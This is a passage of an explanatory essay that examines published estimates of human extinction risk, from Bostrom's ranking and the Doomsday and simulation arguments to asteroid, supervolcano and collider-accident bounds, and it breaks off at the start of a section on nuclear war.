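Four of the first six entries on Bostrom's list depend on technology that was new or still to come. Bostrom wrote that the order was rough and meant as "a basis for further discussion". He gave no probabilities, so the list doesn't show how much more likely he thought one entry was than the next. He ranked events by how likely they were to *cause extinction*, which is why nuclear war, a danger that already existed, could come below a weapon that nobody knew how to make.

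The fourth entry raises the same difficulty as machine descendants, since a superintelligence that outlived us would count as intelligent life from Earth, but Bostrom plainly meant to include it. He left out the war familiar from films, between people and robots of similar intelligence, because he thought it extremely unlikely. He suspected that people overrate disasters that make good stories and underrate those in which everyone dies without warning and no hero intervenes. The same suspicion should apply to some of his own entries, since a swarm of machines that eats the living world also makes a good story.

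Bostrom's remedy was very different from Joy's. One of his crunches is "technological arrest", in which humanity never reaches posthumanity, so by his definition permanently giving up advanced technology for safety would itself be an existential disaster. He also thought that some people would evade bans on profitable technology, and that with a self-copying weapon a single violation could be enough to cause a catastrophe. He proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that vaccines and sensors would come before germ weapons, and defences against nanotechnology before the machines themselves. He called this differential technological development. As a last resort, he would have accepted a pre-emptive attack on a country that refused to regulate the most dangerous machines.

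Bostrom wanted superintelligence to be developed early because it could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The strength of this advice depends on how likely people are to build the superintelligence correctly. Bostrom replied that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway.

### Why the end of a simulation ranks third

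Bostrom places the possibility that we are living in a simulation that gets shut down above superintelligence and germ weapons. He argues that future civilisations may have enough computing power to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, including their minds. If some of them do this many times, simulated people with experiences like ours will far outnumber the original people.

Suppose, for illustration, that one civilisation in a hundred becomes able to simulate its own past, and that each of these runs 10,000 such simulations. On average, there would be 100 simulated histories for every original one. A person who cannot tell from the inside whether their history is simulated should put the chance that it is at 100/101, or about 99%. To avoid this conclusion, one has to believe that hardly any civilisation reaches that stage, or that hardly any of those that reach it run such simulations.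 One could also deny that a simulated person would have experiences at all. Bostrom found the argument gloomy even for people who are sure they are not simulated, because one remaining possibility is that civilisations like ours nearly always fail before reaching that stage.

But being in a simulation would cause extinction only if somebody switched it off, so the risk is the chance that we are in one multiplied by the chance of a shutdown. Bostrom argued at length for the first number and said almost nothing about the second, except that our actions or something unrelated to us might prompt the decision. He thought it would be intellectually dishonest to leave the scenario off the list until someone had refuted the argument. That is a fair reason to include it but does not explain why it should rank third, because an operator who meant to watch the whole of human history would be very unlikely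 to shut the simulation down in any given century.

### The Doomsday argument

The simulation argument is an example of what Bostrom called an indirect method, which starts from a general fact about our situation. The Doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter discovered and Leslie developed, is another example, and it starts from our place in the order of human births. The direct method is to estimate the probability of each danger and subtract the total from one, which requires many guesses about machines that do not exist.

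*A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* introduces the doomsday argument with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, one person appears in each of a hundred numbered cubicles. If it lands tails, people appear only in cubicles 1 to 10. A woman in one of the cubicles opens the door and sees that she is in number 7. She was certain to get a number from 1 to 10 if the coin landed tails, but had only a one in ten chance of doing so if it landed heads, so her number is ten times as likely on tails. She began with even odds and should now think that the coin landed tails with probability 10/11, or about 91%. The reasoning assumes that she can treat herself as a random sample of all the people in the experiment.

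Now put birth order in place of cubicle numbers. About 60 billion people had been born by 2000, on the estimate that Bostrom used. Suppose there are only two possibilities, that 200 billion humans will ever live or that 200 trillion will. Suppose also that, after thinking about bombs, germs and asteroids, someone gives the smaller total a probability of just 1%. If that person is a random sample of all humans, the chance of being any particular one, such as number 60 billion, is one in 200 billion on the smaller total and one in 200 trillion on the larger. The observed position is therefore 1,000 times as likely on the smaller total, and by Bayes' theorem its new probability is

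(0.01 × 1,000) ÷ (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) = 10 ÷ 10.99 ≈ 91%

This matches the answer for the cubicles only by coincidence. The result still depends on the starting figure. *The Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom 2002) started from 5% and arrived at about 98%, but starting from 0.1% would give 50%. The exact position makes no difference, provided that it is below 200 billion.

The smaller total, 200 billion, is less alarming than it sounds because it allows another 140 billion births. A steady population of 12 billion people who each lived for 80 years would have 150 million births a year, and would take more than 900 years to reach that total. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* nevertheless describes a total of 200 billion as extinction within the next century, which would require about 1.4 billion births a year. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains in *Reasoning about doom* that the usual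 formulations of the argument have so many faults that it is hard to get his students to the interesting question behind them.

The physicist Richard Gott published a version of the argument that needs no starting probability. If we are at a random point in the sequence of births, there is a 95% chance that we are not in the first or last 2.5% of it, so the number of births still to come should be between 1/39 and 39 times the number so far. That gives 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more births, or 10 to about 15,600 years at 150 million births a year. Gott had applied the same rule to the Berlin Wall in 1969, with some success. Bostrom rejected this version because it ignores everything else we know. For example, a terrorist with a lorry full of explosives outside Stonehenge should not use the monument's age to estimate how long it will last.

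Bostrom took Leslie's version much more seriously and rejected most of the objections to it, but still thought it "ultimately fails". His reason concerns who belongs in what he called the reference class, the group from which each of us is supposed to be a random sample. A later chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, explains this with another coin toss. Heads creates two men, one with a black beard and one with a white beard, and tails creates only the black-bearded one. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the light on.

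Suppose a man sees that his beard is black. If he treats the present hour as a random sample of all the hours that anyone lives through, somebody sees a black beard in one of the two hours on tails, but in only one of the four on heads. The observation is therefore twice as likely on tails, and the probability of tails rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But Bostrom saw no reason why the man had to count the hours in the dark, or the white-bearded man's hours, in the same class as his own, since the people living through them know different things. If his class contains only the hours in which somebody sees a black beard, he was bound to see one however the coin fell, and the probability stays at 1/2.

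In the same way, a woman who knows that she is roughly the 60 billionth human need not reason as if she might have been the 100 trillionth. If she does not, her estimate stays at 1%. The weakness of this reply is that no fact determines where the class should end, and it is strange for the risk of extinction to depend on such a choice. Bostrom accepted that reasonable people could choose differently. The 91% therefore applies only to people who put all humans, past and future, into one class. Even for them it may not mean that everybody dies, because the total number of humans could also be small if our descendants soon became so different from us that they fell outside the class.

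### The Fermi paradox

Another indirect argument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of life from other planets. If life often arose on planets like ours and went on to colonise space in ways our instruments could detect, we should have noticed by now. Bostrom concluded that at least one step in this process must be extremely improbable, and called it the Great Filter, a term he took from the economist Robin Hanson. We may already have passed it. If not, one possibility is that nearly every civilisation destroys itself soon after reaching our level of technology. Joy had quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan imagining much the same thing, with some civilisations learning to limit what they do and others perishing.

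Bostrom thought we could infer little about our own chances of survival from the lack of any sign of alien life, because several steps in our past may have been improbable enough to explain it. They include the first molecules that copied themselves and the first complex cells. He warned against assuming that a step was improbable because it took a long time. Microbes, for instance, were slow to add enough oxygen to the air for animals to breathe, but they were almost certain to do so eventually.

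Finding traces of life on another planet that had arisen independently of life on Earth would make the early steps look easier and the filter more likely to lie ahead. Bostrom thought that this would be bad news, and that finding the remains of multicellular creatures would be especially depressing. The filter could still be something other than extinction, since a civilisation that never left its planet, or that returned permanently to farming, would be just as hard to detect as an extinct one.

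Bostrom based his claim that new technology was the greater danger on what he knew about the technologies, rather than on humanity's record of surviving natural hazards. Humans have survived those hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, which seems to show that the hazards are small and that new technology is the greater danger. But that record has the same flaw as a record of failed doomsday predictions, since only survivors can look at it.

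### What the 25% covers

After reviewing these arguments, Bostrom gave the figure that people quote most often. In his subjective opinion, setting the probability of an existential disaster "lower than 25% would be misguided", and the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure covers all four of his classes, so it includes permanent tyranny and a stunted posthuman world as well as extinction. He did not say how much of it was extinction.

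Nor did Bostrom give a date. The next paragraph of the paper mentions "a couple of centuries or less", but only to say which risks are greatest on that timescale. Converting his 25% to a rate per century therefore requires assuming a period. The rate is 25% if the period is one century, 5.6% if the risk is spread evenly over five centuries, and 2.8% if it is spread over ten. It is a mistake, for two reasons, to compare Bostrom's figure with Leslie's 30% over five centuries as if both measured the same thing.

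The basis for the figure is also unclear. Bostrom wrote that the indirect arguments added important constraints, but that he had no room to go into the details. Yet he declined to apply the Doomsday argument and thought the Fermi paradox gave only hints. That leaves the simulation argument and his own judgement of nanotechnology, superintelligence and engineered germs, so a reader who is not persuaded by the simulation argument can rely only on his judgement. Bostrom did not think his practical conclusion depended on the number, since he wrote that even a risk of about 1% would deserve very serious attention.

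### Rees's 50-50

Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. The book became famous for a sentence in which he puts the odds that "our present civilisation on earth" will last until 2100 at no better than 50-50. Sir Crispin Tickell quoted the sentence in his Times Higher Education review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*.

Rees explained in an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, that the figure meant a 50% chance that civilisation would suffer a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. When the interviewer called these rather horrendous odds of survival, Rees replied that he meant the survival of civilisation, and added: "I think it is unlikely that everyone is going to be wiped out." Penguin sells his book *Our Final Century* with the subtitle "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", which encourages the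 reading he rejected.

Rees's two versions of his estimate differ slightly, because a civilisation can suffer a terrible setback and still survive. Turning either into a probability of extinction requires a guess about how often such a setback would kill everyone. If one in a hundred did, Rees's 50% would imply a 0.5% chance of extinction by 2100. He could therefore expect a worse century than Bostrom did and still think extinction less likely.

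His reasons were close to Joy's. A few people have always wanted to cause mass destruction, he told Vision, but the damage one person could do was limited. New technology was raising that limit, and the world was so interconnected that a local disaster could affect everyone. He backed the biological part of this fear with a public bet. He had less faith than Joy in giving up research, because scientists cannot predict how others will use a discovery, and the same discovery may lead to both a cure and a weapon. He also expected rules against dangerous uses to be very hard to enforce worldwide.

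Tickell wondered whether Rees was right about the odds, and had more faith in people's ingenuity and good sense once they had recognised a problem. This is close to Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy and has the same weakness, which is that the damage may come before people recognise the problem. Another review, The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called the figure "pretty much guesswork". When asked how he had calculated it in a later interview, Vision's *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, Rees himself said that "we can't really calculate it", and then put the risk of a very severe setback at 50% or more.

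## The view that natural disasters and physics accidents would not end humanity

Some people in these years thought that natural disasters and physics experiments barely belonged on a list of extinction threats. Hal Finney, for example, had removed both from his list. The arguments for doing so rely on records of how often something has happened or how long something has lasted. Nobody could argue this way about nanotechnology, because it has no such record. Where records exist, they support much firmer estimates than Rees's 50-50, but researchers must first correct for the fact that only survivors can study them.

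### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

The most careful version of the argument came later, in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which sought a ceiling on the risk from all natural causes together. The paper based its estimate on how long *Homo sapiens* has existed, which is about 200,000 years, judging by fossils found in Ethiopia. It did not add up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other causes, since any such list might leave something out.

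If natural causes have the same probability r of wiping us out every year, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − r)^t, which is almost exactly e^(−rt) for small r. Setting t to 200,000 gives these results.

| Natural risk per year | Risk per century | Chance of lasting 200,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | Less than 1 in 10^86 |
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | Roughly 1 in a million |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% | 1 in 10 |
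| 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | About 79% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The last column gives the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the risk were that high, not the chance that the risk is that high. Someone with strong independent grounds for believing the risk is 1 in 87,000 could reply that humanity had a one-in-ten chance of surviving and was lucky, but nobody could sensibly say the same about a risk of 1 in 14,000.

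A longer survival record lowers the upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. Fossils from Morocco may push the origin of our species back to 315,000 years ago, which would reduce the two figures to about 1 in 23,000 and 1 in 137,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, gives 1 in 140,000 and 1 in 870,000. But several species of *Homo* have died out since then, so the last two figures apply to the lineage as a whole.

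Leslie's estimate of a 30% risk of extinction over five centuries comes to about 6.9% per century. Even under the loosest ceiling on natural risk, nature can account for at most a tenth of that. A figure like his therefore implies that nearly all of the risk comes from human activity. This supports Bostrom's ranking of new technology above asteroids, but it does not show that the technological risk is high.

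The ceiling applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over those 200,000 years. Modern travel can spread a natural disease that would once have died out in one valley, and a government might now mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. The ceiling also does not cover the collapse of civilisation, because civilisation did not exist for most of that time.

### Whether we were just lucky

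A long record of survival is weak evidence of safety if only a species with a long record could examine it. If humans needed exactly 200,000 years to learn how to date fossils, everyone who dated a fossil would find 200,000 years of survival behind them, however dangerous the world was, because a species that died out sooner would never have learned how. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) concluded in *Anthropic shadow* that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing.

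Snyder-Beattie and colleagues replied by calculating how long a history a species would see if it survived long enough to develop science. In a world where species last 1,000 years on average and science takes a million years on average to appear, almost every species would die out without developing it. The few that did develop it would look back on only about 1,000 years on average. A species that looks back on 200,000 years therefore still has good evidence that its world is safer than that. In this model, which assumes science can arrive by chance at any time, correcting for survival raises the ceiling from 1 in 14,000 to at most about 1 in 12,000.

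The reply fails if humans could not have developed science earlier than they did, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought such a fixed timetable implausible. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). They argued that someone who accepts that humans were this lucky to survive should not rule out that they could have been similarly lucky and developed quickly. They added that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

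The African evidence is fairly weak, because making engravings is far from doing physics. Under one of the models that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rejected as overconfident, science had about a 1% chance of appearing within the first 100,000 years, which is not an absurd estimate. Other species provide better evidence, because we could be here whether or not they had survived. The highest estimate the team cites for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year. The median species in the human family lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, and our own ancestors probably drove some of them to extinction. If natural causes wiped out species like ours every 10,000 years, the fossils would show these species lasting for much less time.

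### Asteroids

The damage from an asteroid depends mostly on its size. Parson (2007) reports in *The Big One* that a rock ten metres across explodes high in the atmosphere more than once a year, with about the energy of an early atomic bomb. One of about fifty metres arrives every few centuries, and the latest one flattened a 50-kilometre circle of Siberian forest in 1908. An asteroid one or two kilometres wide might destroy an area the size of France. If one ten kilometres wide hit, fire, shock waves, tsunamis and several years of dimmed sunlight would kill most people or everyone, but such an impact happens only once in 50 to 100 million years.

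The main uncertainty is whether an impact would kill most people or everyone. Bostrom thought extinction would probably take a body three to ten kilometres across. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that an impact throws up enough dust to seriously disrupt photosynthesis about once in 15 million years, or a chance of 1 in 150,000 per century. Some people might survive even that, so the risk of extinction is smaller still. The same loss of sunlight is why nuclear war is considered a possible cause of extinction.

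These averages stop being the best guide once astronomers know where the asteroids are. When Bostrom wrote in 2002, they had catalogued only a small fraction. By May 2006, according to Parson, they had found 159 of an estimated 200 to 250 asteroids at least a kilometre wide whose orbits pass close to the Earth's. Nine of those might have been five kilometres or larger. Astronomers have now catalogued about 95% of all near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and none of those catalogued is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years.

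The catalogue has therefore lowered the estimated risk. Bostrom's rate for kilometre-sized impacts was about 0.02% per century. If only the uncatalogued 5% of asteroids could hit us unexpectedly, and if they are no more dangerous than the rest, the remaining risk is 5% of 0.02%, or 1 in 100,000 per century. The main gap is comets, because one arriving from the outer solar system for the first time will not be in any catalogue and might be detected only a year or less before impact.

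Astronomers have also shown that they can move an asteroid. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid. The collision shortened its orbit, which had taken nearly twelve hours, by about half an hour. The test succeeded, but Dimorphos could never have threatened humanity. An asteroid ten kilometres wide and equally dense would be about 240,000 times as heavy, so the same impact would change its speed only about 1/240,000 as much. Decades of warning would matter more than the spacecraft in deflecting an asteroid that large.

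The asteroid 2024 YR4, which is roughly sixty metres across, tested the warning system. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024, and by 18 February 2025 they had put the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 at about 3%, a record for an object of its size. Within a week they had lowered the estimate almost to zero.

The estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth rose and then suddenly fell because observations improved, not because anyone had made a mistake. Suppose that the first observations leave an asteroid's future position uncertain along a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth somewhere on it. The chance of a hit is about 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths, and if the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. The next improvement usually shortens the line enough to exclude the Earth, and the chance falls to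 nearly zero. More alarms of this kind are likely as telescopes improve. At worst, 2024 YR4 would have destroyed a city.

Surveys have nearly ruled out an impact this century by an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction. The results vindicate those who ranked this risk low, including Bostrom, who put impacts tenth among his eleven "bangs" when most of the surveying was still to be done.

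### Volcanoes and exploding stars

The volcanic danger that worried people most was a super-eruption, which throws out at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. The largest of the past two million years took place about 74,000 years ago at Toba, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose linked it to genetic evidence that our ancestors had once been very few, and proposed that a volcanic winter had nearly wiped them out.

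Later evidence mostly counts against him. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues review several lines of it. Sediments from Lake Malawi contain Toba's ash but show no sign of a severe volcanic winter in East Africa. Archaeological remains suggest that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Neither finding rules out a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery, because the climate record averages over decades and archaeologists cannot date a campsite to the year.

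Genetic evidence from other apes is harder to reconcile with a volcanic winter that nearly killed off humans across Africa. Such a winter should have hit gorillas and chimpanzees too, yet most great apes show no collapse in numbers at around that time. The possible exceptions are eastern chimpanzees and the orangutans of Sumatra, the island where the volcano erupted.

The frequency of such eruptions is much less certain. One estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite puts them 1.1 million years apart on average, and a newer one only 17,000 years. The newer estimate is reassuring about extinction because, if it is right, our species has already survived about twelve super-eruptions. If each had carried a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all twelve would have been about 1 in 4,000. But a 5% chance each time would fit the record quite well, so survival alone cannot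 show that the next one is harmless.

The table shows each event's chance per century, calculated from the average intervals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected. The chance of extinction is smaller for every event that people might survive.

| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of 1 km or more | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid of 5 km or more | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
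| Super-eruption | 17,000 to 1.1 million years | 1 in 170 to 1 in 11,000 |
| Flood-basalt eruption | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Dangerously close supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

Discover had placed gamma-ray bursts near the top of its list, but they come last here. There is very little reason to expect one, although people could do nothing about it.

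### The scare over the Brookhaven collider

Unlike natural disasters, a catastrophic physics accident has never happened and may be impossible. The argument in these years was about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. Physicists designed it to collide gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light and recreate a form of matter that existed just after the Big Bang.

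*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes a similar worry from January 1978, when a committee in Berkeley, California, spent a day and a half discussing whether an earlier machine might create a dense new form of matter that would swallow the Earth. The committee decided the machine was safe, partly because cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon for billions of years without any such effect. Two physicists mentioned these discussions in a magazine article in 1993, and the FBI later put both men on a list of possible targets of the Unabomber, who was mailing bombs to scientists.

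The RHIC scare began with an article in Scientific American in March 1999. A reader wrote in to ask whether the machine might make a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed this as incredible, but added that the machine might just possibly make "strangelets", which he did not think dangerous. Kapusta doubts that Wilczek's wording gave non-physicists much comfort. In July The Sunday Times ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

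Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the danger from the laboratory's collider. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000), considered three ways the collider might end the world.

The black hole scenario was the easiest to dismiss because, even on unrealistically generous assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision would be 10^22 times too weak to form a black hole.

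The second possibility was that empty space is not in its most stable state, and that a violent enough collision might shift it into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Jaffe and colleagues spent most of their effort on the third. Ordinary nuclei contain two types of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contained many quarks of a third, heavier type, called strange. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract a nearby nucleus, absorb it and become positive. It would then capture electrons until its charge was negative again, absorb another nucleus, and so on. According to Parson, this process could reduce the Earth to a ball about 100 metres across. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would repel nuclei.

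For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable both in bulk and in tiny lumps, its most stable form would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make it. Jaffe and colleagues had reasons to doubt each condition. They were most confident that the collider could not make a strangelet, because strangelets are cold and dense and the collisions are extremely hot. They compared it to producing an ice cube in a furnace. One rough model, which they thought greatly overestimated the chance, predicted one dangerous strangelet in about 10^46 collisions, while RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions.

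### The cosmic-ray argument

All of that relies on theory, and a frightened member of the public might well ask what happens if the theory is wrong. The cosmic-ray argument is meant to answer that question without trusting the theory so much. For strangelets it goes like this:

1. Cosmic rays include iron nuclei, and the Moon has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to protect it. Iron therefore hits iron there about 6 × 10^10 times a second, with at least the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator.
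2. Over five billion years that makes about 10^28 collisions.
3. If any of them had produced a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would now be a lump of strange matter, and it isn't.
4. The chance per collision is therefore unlikely to be much above 1 in 10^28. Multiplying by RHIC's planned 2 × 10^11 collisions gives a ceiling of about 2 × 10^−17 for the whole life of the machine.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "came to rest". On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, so anything they form moves through the rock at high speed and may break up, whereas RHIC's two beams meet head-on and could form something almost motionless. To allow for this difference, Jaffe and colleagues discounted the lunar collisions by a factor of a million, which raised the upper limit to 2 × 10^−11.

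They had also used iron at lower energies, because they thought such collisions were more likely to make strangelets. Counting only gold nuclei at RHIC's full energy leaves about 2 × 10^11 lunar collisions after the discount. That equals the number planned for the collider, so the ceiling becomes 1 and the Moon's survival is no reassurance.

The physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz looked instead at collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Strangelets made there could drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see few enough exploding stars to put an upper limit of 2 × 10^−8 on the risk. This argument fails if strangelets decay within a fraction of a second, because they would vanish before reaching a star but might still last long enough to start consuming the matter around them in a laboratory. Jaffe and colleagues thought the assumptions needed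 to escape both arguments were contrived, but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, criticized the early risk assessments in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he recalled that the first version of the committee's report had said that an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". The committee dropped the phrase after he complained. Kent multiplied such bounds by the six billion people then alive. Even a bound of 2 × 10^−8 allows 120 expected deaths, and the committee's most cautious revised figure, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000. He argued that, to be consistent with the rules on radiation, the risk should be no more than about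 10^−15 a year.

These figures are upper limits, as Kent stressed, and the true risk may well be zero. He objected to the reasoning because evidence from the Moon is unnecessary for physicists who are sure of the theory, while anyone who doubts it needs a much lower limit than that evidence can provide.

### The gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found

The argument about empty space seemed much safer. In 1983 Martin Rees, who later made the 50-50 estimate, and Piet Hut calculated how many cosmic-ray collisions could have affected us by now if they had triggered a change in empty space. The updated figure for iron nuclei at RHIC's energy is about 10^47. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions by that number gives an upper limit of 2 × 10^−36 on the probability that RHIC would trigger such a change.

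But this calculation takes our existence as evidence that no such change has happened, even though we could not have observed one. The destruction would travel at the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming, and all observers would find that their own surroundings had been spared. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that our survival therefore seems compatible even with a universe in which a typical region is destroyed every 10,000 years. The same bias affects any argument from the Earth's survival. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) remarked in *Probing the Improbable* that the collider had by then operated for five years with this flaw in the case for its safety.

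Tegmark and Bostrom assessed the risk from strangelets and black holes by looking at planets and stars whose destruction would not have killed us. The other planets from Mercury to Neptune still exist, as do many stars more than ten billion years old. If such bodies often turned into strange matter or black holes, fewer of them would remain.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to estimate how often changes in empty space destroy regions of the universe. Suppose that each region is destroyed at random, after τ years on average. A region then survives for t years with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 60 times as likely to last 5 billion years as 9.1 billion. Few regions would survive long enough to form planets late, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. The Earth formed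 about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is not especially early. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with estimates of when habitable planets formed, and concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

The risk estimate for RHIC assumed that nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. On that assumption, a natural rate below one per billion years limits the risk from accelerators to 10^−12 a year.

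Kent objected at once. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), he argued that the birth-date argument works only for something that can prevent a planet from forming. Neither an asteroid nor a strangelet can do that. He was right, but in the longer version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him for spotting loopholes and rely on the birth date only for changes in empty space, which would destroy the places where planets would later have formed.

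His other objection is harder to answer. The factor of 1,000 comes from the Brookhaven report, but it falls to ten under the report's more cautious assumptions, which would raise the limit to 10^−10 a year. To defend 10^−12, someone would have to show that the chance of the cautious assumptions being true is less than about one in a trillion, and nobody had tried. Tegmark and Bostrom accounted for selection effects but did not resolve the uncertainties in the physics.

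### Posner's sum

Richard Posner, an American federal judge and a founder of the economic study of law, thought that people who were not physicists should decide whether such risks were worth taking. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he tried to weigh RHIC's costs against its benefits. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about a later collider, works through his calculation.

Posner supposed that RHIC's research was worth $2.1 billion and that the machine would cost $1.7 billion, which leaves a gain of $400 million. He valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion and put the chance that RHIC would cause it at 1 in 10 million a year. The expected loss is then $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years after discounting, which turns the gain into a net loss of about $100 million.

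The result depends entirely on the inputs. Hemel's Harvard Crimson article, *The End of the World As We Know It?*, applied the 1 in 10 million chance to the whole decade, which gives a total expected loss of only $60 million and leaves RHIC with a net benefit of about $340 million. The annual reading fits better, because Posner chose his number from between two published upper limits, 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 500 million, which Parson gives as annual figures. But a number halfway between two upper limits is not an estimate of the actual risk. If no collider can make a dangerous strangelet, the risk is zero, and the physicists Hemel consulted at Harvard thought it was zero or effectively zero.

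The $600 trillion figure is no more reliable. Posner valued each life at only $50,000, reasoning that people accept very small risks for very little money. *The Black Hole Case* rejects this because a death is just as great a loss when the accident that caused it was unlikely. At the more usual $5 million per life, six billion lives are worth $30 quadrillion, and the expected loss rises to $3 billion a year, more than the whole value of the research. Counting future generations raises the loss further.

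Posner's proposals about procedure have lasted better than his calculation. He complained that the members of the Brookhaven committee were physicists who wanted the experiments to go ahead, and he cited a suggestion by the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero that a second team should seriously try to prove the machine dangerous. Posner also wanted a federal board with the power to forbid risky research. Kapusta defended the committee, whose members he thought were independent enough of one another, but agreed that it made sense to have two sides argue the case. Kent's success in getting the first report corrected suggests that a hostile reader would have been useful from the start.

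RHIC made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). WSHU (2026), a local public radio station, reported that it had made more than 300 trillion in all. That is about 1,500 times the number of gold collisions that the safety committee had assumed, though the total includes protons and lighter nuclei. The danger from RHIC is over, but because of the same selection effect, its harmless record is weaker evidence about the next collider than it seems. The safety case for later colliders still rests on the theory, with supporting evidence from the Moon, the planets and the old stars.

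## Whether nuclear war and the famine after it could kill everyone

In 2002 Nick Bostrom ranked nuclear war second among the sudden disasters that might end humanity, above superintelligence and engineered germs. Ravilious (2005), in *What a way to go*, collected experts' fears for the Guardian. Air Marshal Lord Garden, defence spokesman for Britain's Liberal Democrats, told her that a nuclear war could in theory destroy civilisation, but that "the time of that danger has probably passed". The newspaper rated the chance of a global nuclear war within 70 years as low, but gave such a war a danger score of 8, where 10 meant extinction. Forum users were also divided about whether anyone would survive.

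Garden and Bostrom were mostly answering different questions. Garden thought a war unlikely, and Bostrom thought nobody could be sure that people would survive one. Both could be right, because the risk of extinction is the product of two numbers:

P(extinction by nuclear war) = P(all-out war) × P(everyone dies, given such a war)

Bostrom also distinguished between large and small nuclear wars. He wrote that a small one, such as a war between India and Pakistan, was "not an existential risk", because it would not permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Climate scientists have since argued that even a war of that size could starve people on other continents.

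### Blast, fire and fallout

The explosions would leave most people alive. In 2022 Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues modelled six nuclear wars. In the largest, 4,400 warheads hit the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany, each with nearly seven times the power of the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb. The bombs kill about 360 million people, or 5% of the world's 2010 population. Nearly everyone in Africa, South America and southern Asia would survive the first day, and so would many rural people in the countries attacked.

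Fallout is the radioactive dust that an explosion throws up. Much of it lands nearby within a day, but the finest particles can travel around the world. Brian Toon, who helped propose nuclear winter in 1983, estimates that the explosions in a nuclear war would kill about ten times as many people as the fallout, according to CISAC's announcement of his Stanford lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine–Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulation in which even a small war spreads fallout across much of the world. These results are compatible because a dose detectable on another continent may be far too weak to kill. The most thorough recent review of the effects of nuclear war, by the US National Academies, did not cover fallout because Congress had not asked for it.

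### How soot could darken the sky

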